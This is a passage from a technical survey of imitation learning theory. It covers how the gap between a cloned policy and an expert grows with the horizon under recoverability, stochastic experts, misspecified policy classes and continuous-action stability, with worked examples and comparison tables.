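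The table shows what each learner needs in an MDP of this kind with S states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Expert data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | S demonstrations | Gap of order T |
| STAGGER | ST labels | Gap of order T |
| WARM-STAGGER | S/T demonstrations and a few labels | Matches the expert |

Cloning fails because the demonstrations rarely show any particular slope state and never show b′. STAGGER fails because its early policies fall off the cliff before they have seen much of the edge. WARM-STAGGER first learns how to act on the edge by discarding every policy that disagrees with the demonstrations. It then runs the remaining policies and collects expert labels, and a label in b′ is enough to learn how to get back to the edge. It doesn't have to learn the slope states, because it can now recover from mistakes there.

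In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states, T = 100 and β = 0.08, cloning did poorly even when the demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER had to explore the edge when it started with 200 demonstrated steps. With 800 demonstrated steps, it reached a given return at a much lower total cost than either cloning or STAGGER.

The constant u would not have predicted this success. In the simulation only steps on the edge earn a reward, so the drop at b makes u about T and R/u about 1. The uT log|Π|/N bound therefore suggests that interaction gives no benefit. But u measures the reward lost through the worst possible mistake, which the demonstrations had already taught the learner to avoid. The labels were needed only for the remaining mistakes, which the expert could correct with little loss of reward.

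On the simulated robots, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER when labels and demonstrated steps cost the same. When labels cost twice as much, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of demonstrations did better than both single-source methods.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

So far, interaction has helped by reducing the harm mistakes do over a long horizon. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find that interaction can also let the learner use a simpler model. Suppose two ramps lead to the same road and take equally long, and the driver chooses between them by a rule too complicated for a small network to learn. The network can't copy the driver, but it can represent that both ramps are equally good. More generally, the expert's action-value function Q^π* can be much simpler than its policy.

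A learner that relies on values may take the ramp the driver avoided and reach states that no demonstration covers, where it needs the expert's labels. Viano and colleagues prove that an interactive algorithm, OVI, succeeds whenever its class of candidate functions contains Q^π*. They also prove that, under this condition alone, any algorithm that has only demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

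OVI learns one step at a time, as forward training does, using the expert's actions without observing rewards. Its guarantee does not depend on u, but the number of labels grows with the fifth power of the horizon and the fourth power of the largest total payoff. That bound is far weaker than STAGGER's, but it covers learners that STAGGER's excludes. In experiments with an expert network of width 64, OVI's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

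### An expert who can label any state

All these interactive guarantees assume an expert who can give the right action in every state the learner reaches, however unusual. The learner that remembers every label depends on this most directly, because it errs at most once per state and time step only if the first label is correct. Suppose a human labeler always gives the same wrong action in one of every hundred states. A learner that copies the labels perfectly then has an error of about 0.01 on the states it visits, and with u = 3 and T = 3,000 it can lose up to 90 steps.

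Li and Zhang note that people can be inconsistent when they label states after the fact, and that many practical systems instead have the expert take over during the episode. A driver who grabs the wheel as the car nears the edge of the lane produces a short demonstration of recovery while getting normal feedback from the car. This may take less effort than labeling the same number of states separately, which could make interaction more attractive than a fixed C suggests. However, the demonstration covers only the mistakes the driver chose to interrupt, so the learner still has no labels for states beyond the point of interruption.

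## Does the growth rate depend on the environment alone?

The growth rate does not depend on the environment alone. For the same driver on the same road, the gap between driver and clone can grow linearly or quadratically with the horizon. The rate also depends on how the learner represents its policy, whether the driver chooses at random, and whether the policy class contains the driver.

The strongest evidence is a guarantee for behavior cloning that does not depend on the recoverability constant u. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π (realizability), a clone trained on n demonstrations has a gap of at most order T log|Π|/n in every MDP whose per-step costs lie between 0 and 1, including CLIFF.

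### Counting episodes instead of steps

The quadratic bound starts from the error per step, ε. The new analysis starts from q, the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. If every policy in Π is deterministic, the argument goes as follows:

1. A policy that departs from the expert with probability q per episode agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). By a union bound over the |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy with q above log(|Π|/δ)/n agrees with them all is at most δ. The expert is one of the candidates and agrees with them all, so the clone, which has the fewest disagreements, does too. With probability at least 1 − δ, its q is therefore at most log(|Π|/δ)/n.
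2. Until the first disagreement, the expert and the clone take the same actions in the same states. The chance that a disagreement ever happens is therefore the same whether the expert drives or the clone does. Unlike ε, q has the same value on both.
3. An episode without a disagreement costs exactly what the expert's would. Any other episode costs at most T more, so the gap is at most qT.

The last step already assumes that a mistake loses everything, so a trap cannot make the result worse. The constant u does not appear because the argument does not limit the damage after the first mistake.

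The older analysis also assumed a loss of T for every episode with a disagreement, but it bounded the chance of a disagreement by Tε and then substituted log|Π|/n for ε. This is loose because training rules out clones whose chance of disagreement is near Tε. Suppose two clones both have ε = 0.001 on the expert's states, with T = 100. One errs at random steps and departs from the expert in 9.5% of drives. The other has never seen hail and errs at every step of the drives with hail, which are one in a thousand, so it departs in only 0.1% of drives. With log|Π| = 10 and 10,000 demonstrations, log|Π|/n is 0.001, which is about the highest chance q of departing that a clone can have and still survive training. The hail clone might survive, but about 950 demonstrations contradict the other one.

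If a clone's errors fall at random steps, its per-step error ε after training must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T, to about 0.00001 at T = 100. Losses in CLIFF grew quadratically because ε was held at 0.001 as the episode got longer. Training on this many demonstrations would not leave ε that high.

Cloning usually minimizes the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over all demonstrated steps, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. This is the same as choosing the policy under which the demonstrated episodes are most likely, because the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy. Foster and colleagues prove the linear bound for this loss even when some candidates are stochastic. They compare the clone's and the expert's distributions over episodes using the squared Hellinger distance, which takes the square roots of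 the two probabilities of each possible episode and adds up the squared differences.

They also prove that counting wrong actions gives the same rate when every policy is deterministic and training finds one that fits the demonstrations perfectly. If training stops short of the best fit by ε_opt, the gap can reach the order of T²ε_opt with the counting loss, but only Tε_opt with the log loss. This comparison overstates the log loss's advantage. The counting loss averages over the steps of an episode while the log loss adds them up, so the same ε_opt allows T times as many mistakes with the counting loss.

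### One rule for every step, or one rule per step

The bound T log|Π|/n is linear in T only if log|Π| does not grow with T. This is true if the clone uses the same rule at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. For a finite MDP, log|Π| is then |S| log|A|. If the clone has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| is T times as large, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 demonstrations of a 100-step task, and the logarithm of the number of candidate rules is 10. If one rule serves all steps, log|Π| is 10 and the bound is 100 × 10/10,000 = 0.1 steps of reward. If each step has its own rule, log|Π| is 100 × 10 = 1,000 and the bound is 10 steps of reward. The environment and the expert can be the same in both cases.

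A separate rule for each step is harder to learn because each demonstration contains only one example of each rule, which is why the rare junctions above a drop were hard to learn. But actions can vary with the step without causing this problem. Foster and colleagues consider policies that weigh d features of the state and action, where the features may change with the step but the weights stay the same. The gap is then of order Td/n, up to logarithmic factors.

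Sharing a network across steps does not guarantee that log|Π| stays fixed, because longer tasks can need more complicated rules. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closes in the right order. The model earned a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, so the theory predicts that the gap between the model and the expert would not grow with T if log|Π| stayed fixed. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap did grow with T, and so did a rough measure of the complexity of the expert's network, the logarithm of the product of the sizes of its weight matrices.

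In a driving game where a collision sends the car to an absorbing state, the gap rose only slightly with T, and the complexity measure also rose much less than for brackets. On Walker2d and BeamRider, with one expert for all lengths and the total reward held at about 1, the gap did not grow with T. These results fit the theory, although the complexity measure is only a proxy for how much data the clone needs.

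### Why labels do not help in general

Asking the expert for labels cannot improve on the linear bound in general, even when each mistake loses little reward. Foster and colleagues prove that for any n and T there is an MDP with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1 in which every algorithm, including interactive ones, has an expected gap of at least order T/n.

A simple MDP with these properties has a common state and a rare one. Each episode starts in the rare state with probability 1/n and stays in its starting state whatever the learner does. Every action in the common state gives a reward of 1. In the rare state, the expert always takes the same action, and only that action gives a reward of 1. A single wrong action reduces the total reward by 1, so u = 1. But 37% of the time, none of the n demonstrations starts in the rare state, and the learner has to guess the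 expert's action there. If it guesses wrong, it gets no reward in any episode that starts there, so its expected gap is about 0.18T/n. A learner that runs n episodes of its own and asks for labels is just as unlikely to start in the rare state.

The separation theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues gives interaction an advantage of T/u, but it does not contradict this result because their learner has a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues prove that a version of DAgger has a gap of at most order u · Σ_t log|Π_t|/n, up to a factor logarithmic in T, where Π_t is the set of rules available at step t. The table gives this bound and the cloning bound for the example above, with u = 1.

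| | Cloning | Expert labels on the learner's own episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A separate rule for each step | 10 | 0.1 |

Labels help in the bottom row because they replace one factor of T with u. Cloning already avoids that factor of T in the top row.

The DAgger bound in the top row is also pessimistic. As Li and Zhang point out, this version of DAgger trains a different policy for each step, so it learns the shared rule T times. Their STAGGER algorithm learns it only once. In the MDP with the rare starting state, n demonstrations contain nT labelled steps. If labelling a step takes no more effort than demonstrating one, the same effort covers nT episodes with one label each. About T of those episodes start in the rare state, compared with about one of the n demonstrations. Interaction helps here because it samples more starting states, not because of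 recovery.

A different change to the environment can make interaction much more powerful. In an example they call somewhat contrived, Foster and colleagues add a state to their hard MDP that reveals which of the two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits this state, so neither learning from demonstrations nor DAgger can use it. An algorithm that deliberately visits it identifies the expert's policy after a handful of episodes, even if the reward is such that u = T, so recoverability does not matter in this environment.

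### Experts who choose at random

The argument about q fails if the expert is stochastic. A driver who chooses between two ramps by coin toss would disagree with a perfect copy of himself on half of all drives.

Imitation is also harder when the expert chooses randomly. Suppose the road forks at the first step. One branch gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives none, and nobody can switch branches. The expert takes the rewarding branch half the time. The learner never sees the reward, so it can only copy this frequency, and its estimate from n demonstrations is typically off by about 0.5/√n. The resulting gap in expected total reward is about T times as large, or 0.5 for n = 10,000 and T = 100. If T doubles, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the gap the same.

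Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with three states, two actions and only two candidate policies in which, with probability at least 1/8, the gap after n demonstrations is at least of the order of T/√n. For a fixed n, this bound grows linearly with T, so the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed gap grows quadratically. Labels from the expert do not help, because each is only another random draw from the expert's action distribution.

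In the fork example, the clone is as likely to take the rewarded branch too often as too rarely, so its average gap over many training sets is close to zero. This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could prove in 2020 that the average gap shrinks like 1/n in finite MDPs, even for stochastic experts. But a single clone is still typically off by 0.5 steps.

Recoverability matters again for stochastic experts, because it limits how much each random choice can change the outcome. Let V_t(s) be the total reward the expert expects from state s at step t, before it has chosen an action. Foster and colleagues define the variance

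σ² = Σ_t E((Q_t^π*(s, a) − V_t(s))²),

with s and a drawn from the expert's own episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap of a clone trained with the log loss is then at most of the order of

√(σ² log|Π|/n) + T log|Π|/n.

If the expert is deterministic, σ² is zero and only the linear term remains. In the fork example, σ² is about T²/4, because the first choice moves the expected total from T/2 to either T or 0.

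Bounding the signed recoverability constant µ̃ restores linear growth. This constant is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected total when the expert acts from the next step on. No term in the sum for σ² can exceed µ̃², so σ² is at most µ̃²T. The terms add because the effect of each random choice averages zero, whatever happened before it, so effects at different steps are uncorrelated and often offset one another. The total therefore typically varies by at most about µ̃√T, whereas it could vary by µ̃T if every choice changed it in the same direction.

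The table shows roughly how many demonstrations the bounds require for a gap of one step of reward, again with log|Π| = 10 and constants dropped.

| Horizon T | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert, µ̃ = 1 | Stochastic expert, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 10,500 | 1,600,000 |

The proof has to bound the clone's performance gap using the variance under the expert. By the performance difference lemma, the gap equals the average total excess cost over the clone's episodes, and this average is zero over the expert's episodes. If two distributions are close in Hellinger distance, a quantity with small variance under both has nearly the same average under both. But the excess costs could vary much more under the clone, so Foster and colleagues stop the sum once it exceeds a level it almost never reaches under the expert.

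A small µ̃ is sufficient for slow growth but not necessary, because σ² depends only on actions that the expert sometimes takes. Suppose a driver on a mountain road chooses at random between two equally good lanes. One wrong action can send the car over the edge, so u and µ̃ are both about T, but σ² is zero and the growth is linear. The growth rate therefore also depends on whether the expert's random choices have lasting consequences.

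### Experts the learner cannot copy

These results all assume that Π contains the expert. Often it does not, for example when a car with only cameras has to copy a driver who can hear sirens. More data then cannot reduce the clone's error to zero, and the q argument's assumption that some candidate fits every demonstration no longer holds.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. In the Easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, so ε falls to zero and cloning works in any environment. In the Hard regime, the class lacks the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The bound for cloning is T²ε, and reducing it to uTε requires an expert to label the states the learner visits.

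The Goldilocks regime lies between the easy and hard regimes. The learner's policy class still does not contain the expert, but the ratio C of the learner's to the expert's probability of visiting any state is finite, so the TCuε bound on plain behavior cloning applies. Whether C is finite depends largely on the environment, for example on whether gusts of wind sometimes push the expert off course.

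Spencer and colleagues propose to remove C with a family of algorithms called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. One version works as follows:

1. It runs the current policy in the simulator to find out which states the policy visits.
2. It estimates how much more likely each demonstrated state is under the policy than under the expert.
3. It trains a new policy on the demonstrations, weighting each example by this ratio, and repeats.

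If a gust puts the expert off course in one step out of 50 and the learner is off course nearly all the time, the expert's off-course examples get almost 50 times their original weight. A policy class with limited capacity then uses more of that capacity on recovering and less on parts of the road the learner rarely visits. The gap is at most uT(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios.

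The ε in that bound is the error after reweighting, which may be much larger than the error on plain demonstrations. The bound also still contains the recoverability constant u, so it can still be quadratic in CLIFF. Plain cloning already solves the standard benchmarks, so they could not show an advantage over it.

### How the log loss chooses among imperfect policies

When no candidate policy is perfect, the training loss determines which imperfect one the learner gets. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines this for the log loss. Its main example is a language model, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a piece of text), but most of its results apply to imitation learning in general.

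For example, suppose only two policies are available to copy a deterministic driver on a mountain road, where it hails on one drive in 100,000. Policy A copies the driver perfectly unless it hails, in which case it gives the driver's action a probability of only 1/100 at every step. Policy B gives the driver's action a probability of 0.99996 at every step and drives off the edge with the remaining probability.

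A's log loss is log(100), about 4.6, on each step in hail, which averages 0.000046 per step over all drives. B's is 0.00004 per step. With enough demonstrations, training therefore picks B at every horizon, although B is far worse on this road.

| Horizon T | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.004 | 3.2 |

The better policy's loss grows linearly, while that of the chosen policy, B, grows quadratically. On a road where the car returned to its lane one step after each mistake, B would lose only 0.004 steps at T = 100, and its loss would also grow linearly. The quadratic growth here therefore requires both an imperfect policy class and an environment where mistakes are hard to recover from.

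Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the expert is never more than W times as likely as any candidate to take an action. With unlimited data, the clone's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is then at most on the order of T log W times the best candidate's. In the example, W is 100, so T log W is about 460 at T = 100, and B departs from the driver about 400 times as often as A. If W is unbounded, training with the log loss can fail completely. The multiple also grows as the required confidence increases, which Rohatgi and colleagues correct by training on several parts of the data and choosing among the resulting policies.

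The ρ-estimator from the statistics literature keeps the multiple constant whatever T is. It compares pairs of candidates by the probability each gives to a whole episode, and one episode can shift the comparison by at most 1. A drive in hail then counts for at most 1 against A, instead of 460, and the estimator selects A. However, it has to find the policy whose least favorable comparison with any other candidate is as good as possible, which is impractical for neural networks.

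They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that trains on a sum of per-step losses can reduce the multiple below the order of T. This holds even with unlimited data, and it covers forward training, which uses expert labels on the learner's own states. This result's practical importance is uncertain, because in their construction the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−T). The result for the log loss itself doesn't have this weakness.

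In all of these results, the environment matters only through how much a departure from the expert worsens performance. For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most about 4T times the squared Hellinger distance. Combining this with the multiple of T log W gives a bound that is quadratic in T, even if the best candidate departs from the expert equally rarely at every horizon.

### Practicing with a limited policy class

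A learner that practices in the environment can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes greatly reduce its performance. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a learner. Its algorithm, GUITAR, works much like FILTER. It alternates between finding a reward function that separates the expert from the learner and improving the learner's policy by restarting from chosen states.

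The bound depends on the policy completeness error, ε_Π, which is defined by comparing two average improvements over the learner's current policy at the states the expert visits. The first comes from choosing the best possible action in every state, and the second is the largest that any single policy in Π can achieve. ε_Π is the largest difference between the two across all policies the learner might hold and all candidate reward functions. With enough practice and expert data, the performance gap between the learner and the expert is at most Tε_Π.

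The growth is linear, as the paper presents it, only if ε_Π stays fixed, and ε_Π can be as large as T. For example, suppose a truck imitates the driver of a sports car but cannot brake as late. On a road with wide run-off areas, the truck loses a few steps each time it misses a braking point, so ε_Π is small at any horizon. On a road above a ravine, it can lose all the remaining steps, so ε_Π grows with T and the bound is quadratic again. Because the learner's own policy acts after the compared action, ε_Π resembles learner recoverability, averaged over the expert's states.

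Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a known lower bound to show that, without some condition of this kind, a learner may need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with T, even if the expert reveals its exact action-values. If the transition probabilities are known and computation is unlimited, an algorithm that compares every pair of candidate policies has a loss that grows linearly with the effective horizon. The error of the best candidate is measured by how far its visits differ from the expert's, so it already includes the consequences of a fall.

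A limited learner may also be unable to reach the states the expert visits, in which case practicing there wastes effort. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Training worked best when it started from states visited by a weaker policy that the robot could follow. In theory, the best starting states are those that the best policy in Π would visit.

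### Growth rates compared

The table lists the main upper bounds for costs between 0 and 1 per step, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. When the policy class Π contains the expert, n is the number of demonstrations or fully labelled episodes. L is log|Π| if all steps share a rule, and otherwise the log of the number of rules available at a single step. When Π does not contain the expert, the bounds assume unlimited data, and ε is the error that remains.

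| Policy class | Expert | Learner's access | Environment | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the expert, one rule for all steps | Deterministic | Demonstrations | Any, traps included | TL/n |
| Contains the expert, separate rule per step | Deterministic | Demonstrations | Any | T²L/n |
| Contains the expert, separate rule per step | Deterministic | Labels for whole episodes | Recoverability constant u | uTL/n |
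| Contains the expert, one rule for all steps | Stochastic | Demonstrations | Any | T√(L/n), so n must grow with T² |
| Contains the expert, one rule for all steps | Stochastic | Demonstrations | Signed constant µ̃ | µ̃√(TL/n) + TL/n, so n must grow with T |
| Lacks the expert | Deterministic | Demonstrations | Any | T²ε |
| Lacks the expert | Deterministic | Demonstrations | Ratio C and constant u | CuTε |
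| Lacks the expert | Deterministic | Demonstrations and a simulator | Finite C and constant u | uTε, with ε after reweighting |
| Lacks the expert | Deterministic | Labels on the learner's states | Constant u | uTε, with ε on the learner's states |
| Lacks the expert | Either | Demonstrations and practice with restarts | Completeness error ε_Π | Tε_Π |

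## What plays the role of recoverability when actions are continuous?

When actions are continuous, stability plays the role of recoverability. Stability describes whether a small deviation from the expert's path shrinks or grows over later steps. The bounds in the previous sections mostly count wrong actions, which isn't useful when an action is a real number, such as a steering angle or a robot's joint speed.

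When actions are continuous, a clone almost never matches the expert's action exactly, so nearly all its actions count as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner sees n exact samples of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. The learner can get its average error down to order 1/n, but in the worst case its predictions are almost never exactly right. The error rate ε is then 1, so the T²ε bound becomes T², more than the largest possible loss in an episode. The linear bound of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee either, because the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in every episode.

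In this section, ε is therefore the size of the clone's action error, not the probability of one.

### Deviations that shrink, persist or grow

Suppose the road slopes down on both sides of the middle of the lane, so that a car steered straight ahead moves 5% further from the middle at every step. The driver would correct by 15% of any deviation, leaving 90% of it after each step. But this driver always stays exactly in the middle, so the demonstrations don't show how strongly to steer back.

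Let e(t) be the clone's distance from the middle after t steps, with e(0) = 0. At each step, the clone's steering error pushes the car sideways by ε, and the existing deviation is multiplied by a factor λ:

e(t + 1) = λe(t) + ε.

The solution is e(t) = ε(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ), or tε if λ = 1. The table compares three clones that differ only in how they respond to a deviation from the middle of the lane. Distances are in units of ε.

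| Clone's response | λ | Deviation at T = 100 | Summed deviation, T = 100 | Summed deviation, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back by 15% | 0.9 | 10 | 910 | 1,910 |
| Steers back by 5% | 1 | 100 | 5,050 | 20,100 |
| Steers 5% further out | 1.1 | 138,000 | 1.5 million | 21 billion |

With λ = 0.9, the deviation settles at 10ε, and the sum of deviations grows linearly with T. With λ = 1, nothing corrects earlier errors, and the sum is about εT²/2. Quadratic growth is the borderline case between contraction (λ < 1) and exponential expansion (λ > 1).

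More accurate training helps much less when λ is above 1. If ε is 1 millimeter, the clone with λ = 1.1 is a meter from the middle after 49 steps. Halving ε delays this only to step 56, whereas it doubles the time for the clone with λ = 1, from 1,000 steps to 2,000. If each step costs at most 1, an episode still can't cost more than T. Small errors become large exponentially fast, but the cost per step then levels off.

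The appendix of *SegDiff* (2026), a robot manipulation paper, derives a similar recursion for general systems. The recursion's growth factor is the sensitivity of the next state to the current state, plus its sensitivity to the action times the policy's sensitivity to the state. This is a worst case, because it adds the policy's response even when that response is a correction. For the first clone in the table it gives 1.05 + 0.15 = 1.2, although the true factor is 0.9. The paper calls the resulting growth at least quadratic, but this holds only if the factor is 1 or more.

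### Three systems that may or may not be stable

Control theory has a general version of the condition λ < 1. Take two runs of the same system, with states x_t and x'_t and actions a_t and a'_t. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

|x_{t+1} − x'_{t+1}| ≤ Cλ^t |x_1 − x'_1| + Σ_k Cλ^(t−k) |a_k − a'_k|, with k running from 1 to t.

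The first term bounds the effect of a different starting state, and the second bounds the effect of each past difference in actions. Both shrink by a factor of λ per step, and C allows for some initial growth.

This definition can apply to three different systems:

- **The uncontrolled system.** Both runs follow fixed lists of actions that do not respond to the state. On the sloping road λ is 1.05, so this system is unstable.
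- **The system under the expert.** The expert chooses the actions in both runs, and the differences a_k − a'_k are outside pushes added to them. On the sloping road λ is 0.9.
- **The system under the clone.** The clone chooses the actions instead. In the table λ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as a counterpart of recoverability for continuous control. Stability under the expert corresponds to the constant u, and stability under the clone to learner recoverability.

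The second correspondence follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in state or action, and that the clone's action changes by at most L per unit of distance in state. An action error of size ε changes the cost of its own step by at most ε. After j more steps, the state differs by at most Cλ^(j−1)ε and the clone's action by at most L times that. Adding up all later steps gives a total of at most

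ε(1 + (1 + L)C/(1 − λ)) ≤ εC(2 + L)/(1 − λ).

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this last bound. For the first clone in the table, C = 1, L = 0.15 and λ = 0.9, so each action error adds at most 21.5 times its size to the imitation gap, whatever the horizon. The gap is therefore at most 21.5 times the sum of the clone's action errors on the expert's states.

As with mixing, it matters which states we measure the error on. At a distance e from the middle of the lane, the driver would steer back by 15% of e, but the third clone steers further out by 5% of e, so its action error is 0.2e + ε. We can describe the clone's path with the driver's factor of 0.9 and this growing error, or with the clone's own factor of 1.1 and the constant error ε it makes in the middle of the lane. Both give the same next distance, because 0.9e + 0.2e + ε = 1.1e + ε. Combining the driver's 0.9 with the constant ε would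 wrongly predict that the clone settles 10ε from the middle.

Ordinary cloning does nothing to make the system stable under the clone's control. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), clones that choose one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, averaged over 51 robot manipulation tasks. Stable-BC, a version of cloning designed to make the system stable, succeeded in 9.8%. The comparison doesn't show how many of the failures came from instability.

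### A stable expert does not guarantee a stable clone

On the sloping road, the uncontrolled system is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both without control and under the expert.

In this setting, the dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth. The learner does not know the dynamics and has n demonstrations, with no further access to the environment or the expert. It must return a simple policy, meaning one where the action depends only on the current state, the average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise has the same distribution in every state. A typical example is a neural network that outputs a steering angle, with or without Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

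They construct a family of such problems in which some algorithm has a total action error on the expert's states of at most the order of ε_n = n^(−s/k). Here s describes how smooth the expert's rule is and k is the number of state variables it depends on. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem where the expected gap is at least of the order of

min(1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

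where L and M limit how steeply the clone's average action can change with the state and how sharply it can bend. The first term doubles about every 14 steps. If ε_n shrinks like 1/√n, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations for every 14 steps added to the task. The second term is the price of avoiding this growth by departing from the expert on the demonstrated states.

The bound depends only on the form of the final policy, so changing the training method does not help. It covers offline reinforcement learning, even with a known cost function, and any adversarial method that does not interact with the environment.

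The reason is that the learner cannot tell two systems apart. In both, the state consists of a forward position y, which the demonstrations cover, and a sideways deviation x, which is zero in the demonstrations. The action has two components, a_x and a_y. For one value of the construction's adjustable parameter, the systems are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + a_x | −0.875x + 0.75y + a_x |
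| Next y | −0.75x + a_y | a_y |
| Expert's a_x | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Expert's a_y | 0.75x | 0 |

Each expert brings any deviation to zero in one step. Both systems are also stable without control. In system B, x changes sign and shrinks in magnitude by 12.5% at each step. In system A, a sideways deviation changes y, which then pushes x back.

The demonstrations contain only states with x = 0, where both experts choose a_x = −0.75y and a_y = 0. A clone that copies this cancels the effect of y on x, which removes the feedback that kept system A stable. The clone must then correct sideways deviations itself, but the demonstrations don't determine in which direction. A smooth policy is nearly linear near x = 0, so suppose the clone adds cx to a_x for a constant c. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + c in system A and by c − 0.875 in system B. The best compromise is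 c = −0.3125, which multiplies the size of the deviation by about 1.19 per step in both systems, or by about 31 over 20 steps. Copying system A's expert exactly would be perfect in A but would multiply the size of the deviation by 2.375 per step in B. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert.

The clone also needs an initial deviation to amplify. In the construction, half the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert follows a nonlinear rule that the learner can only approximate. After one step in these episodes, the expert is exactly at zero and the clone is about ε_n to the side.

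As in LOOP, the demonstrations never show the expert's one-step correction. A clone in LOOP can learn to stay in the demonstrated states, where it doesn't need the correction, but a clone with real-valued actions always leaves those states, if only slightly.

If the learner knew the dynamics, it could in principle solve the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Policies that are not simple can also help. Suppose the next state is either 1.5 or −1.5 times the current one, plus the action, and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that multiplies the state by a fixed number makes any deviation from zero grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per step under one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between the action that cancels the state under one sign and the action that cancels it under the other brings the state to zero within two steps and keeps it there.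 A policy with memory can infer the sign from one step.

However, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every kind of policy, including these. If the uncontrolled system may be unstable and has at least on the order of log T state variables, the gap is at least on the order of min(2^T ε_n, 1), even though the system is stable under the expert.

In simulations of the hard stable system, a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning strayed further from the expert as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because their effects die out in the uncontrolled system. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than the ordinary cloned policy, and better still when they executed four or eight actions at a time.

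### When blocks of actions are enough

The clone in systems A and B fails because it responds to deviations in the wrong way. If the uncontrolled system is stable, the clone can avoid this by responding less often. One way to do this is action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, predicts a block of actions, and executes the whole block before observing the state again.

For example, suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step while the clone isn't responding to them, and its response at the start of each block can multiply them by up to 5. After a block of 16 steps, a deviation is at most 5 × 0.9^16 ≈ 0.93 times its size before the block, so the system under the clone is stable. If deviations halve at every step, blocks of three steps are enough.

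Zhang and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions:

1. The uncontrolled system is exponentially incrementally stable.
2. The clone's action changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance in state.
3. The planned actions are those of a policy that is stable in some simulated system, which does not need to resemble the real one.

The blocks then only need to be longer than a threshold that grows with the logarithm of C and L. Above that threshold, the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant, independent of T, times the total squared action error on the expert's states. A limitation is that ordinary training does not enforce the third condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a training penalty or the design of the network could enforce it.

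The clone has to execute the blocks, not just predict them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 demonstrations on a precise task from the robomimic benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer blocks greatly improved the success rate, while training the model to predict further ahead had only a small and temporary effect. The clone commanded positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them. That controller stabilizes the system the clone acts on. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, executing actions in blocks severely hurt performance.

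On the sloping road, blocks would also be the wrong choice. *SegDiff* argues that blocks slow the growth of error because only the system's own factor multiplies the deviation inside a block. That factor is 1.05, which is better than the third clone's 1.1 but worse than the 0.9 of a clone that has learned to steer back. At 1.05, a deviation still grows 131-fold in 100 steps. Real robots may often fail the stability condition too, since *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) found few confidently stable states in twelve manipulation tasks.

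### When the demonstrations need perturbing

If the uncontrolled system is unstable, the lower bound that covers every kind of policy applies, so the data has to change. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple method that adds a random push to each of the expert's actions during some demonstrations, but records the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the effects of the pushes, so the demonstrations show how to do this. The pushes serve the same purpose as the gusts of wind in the earlier driving example.

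In systems A and B, one push is enough to identify the right correction. If the push moves the state 0.1 sideways from zero, the expert responds with a_x = −0.15 in system A and a_x = 0.0875 in system B.

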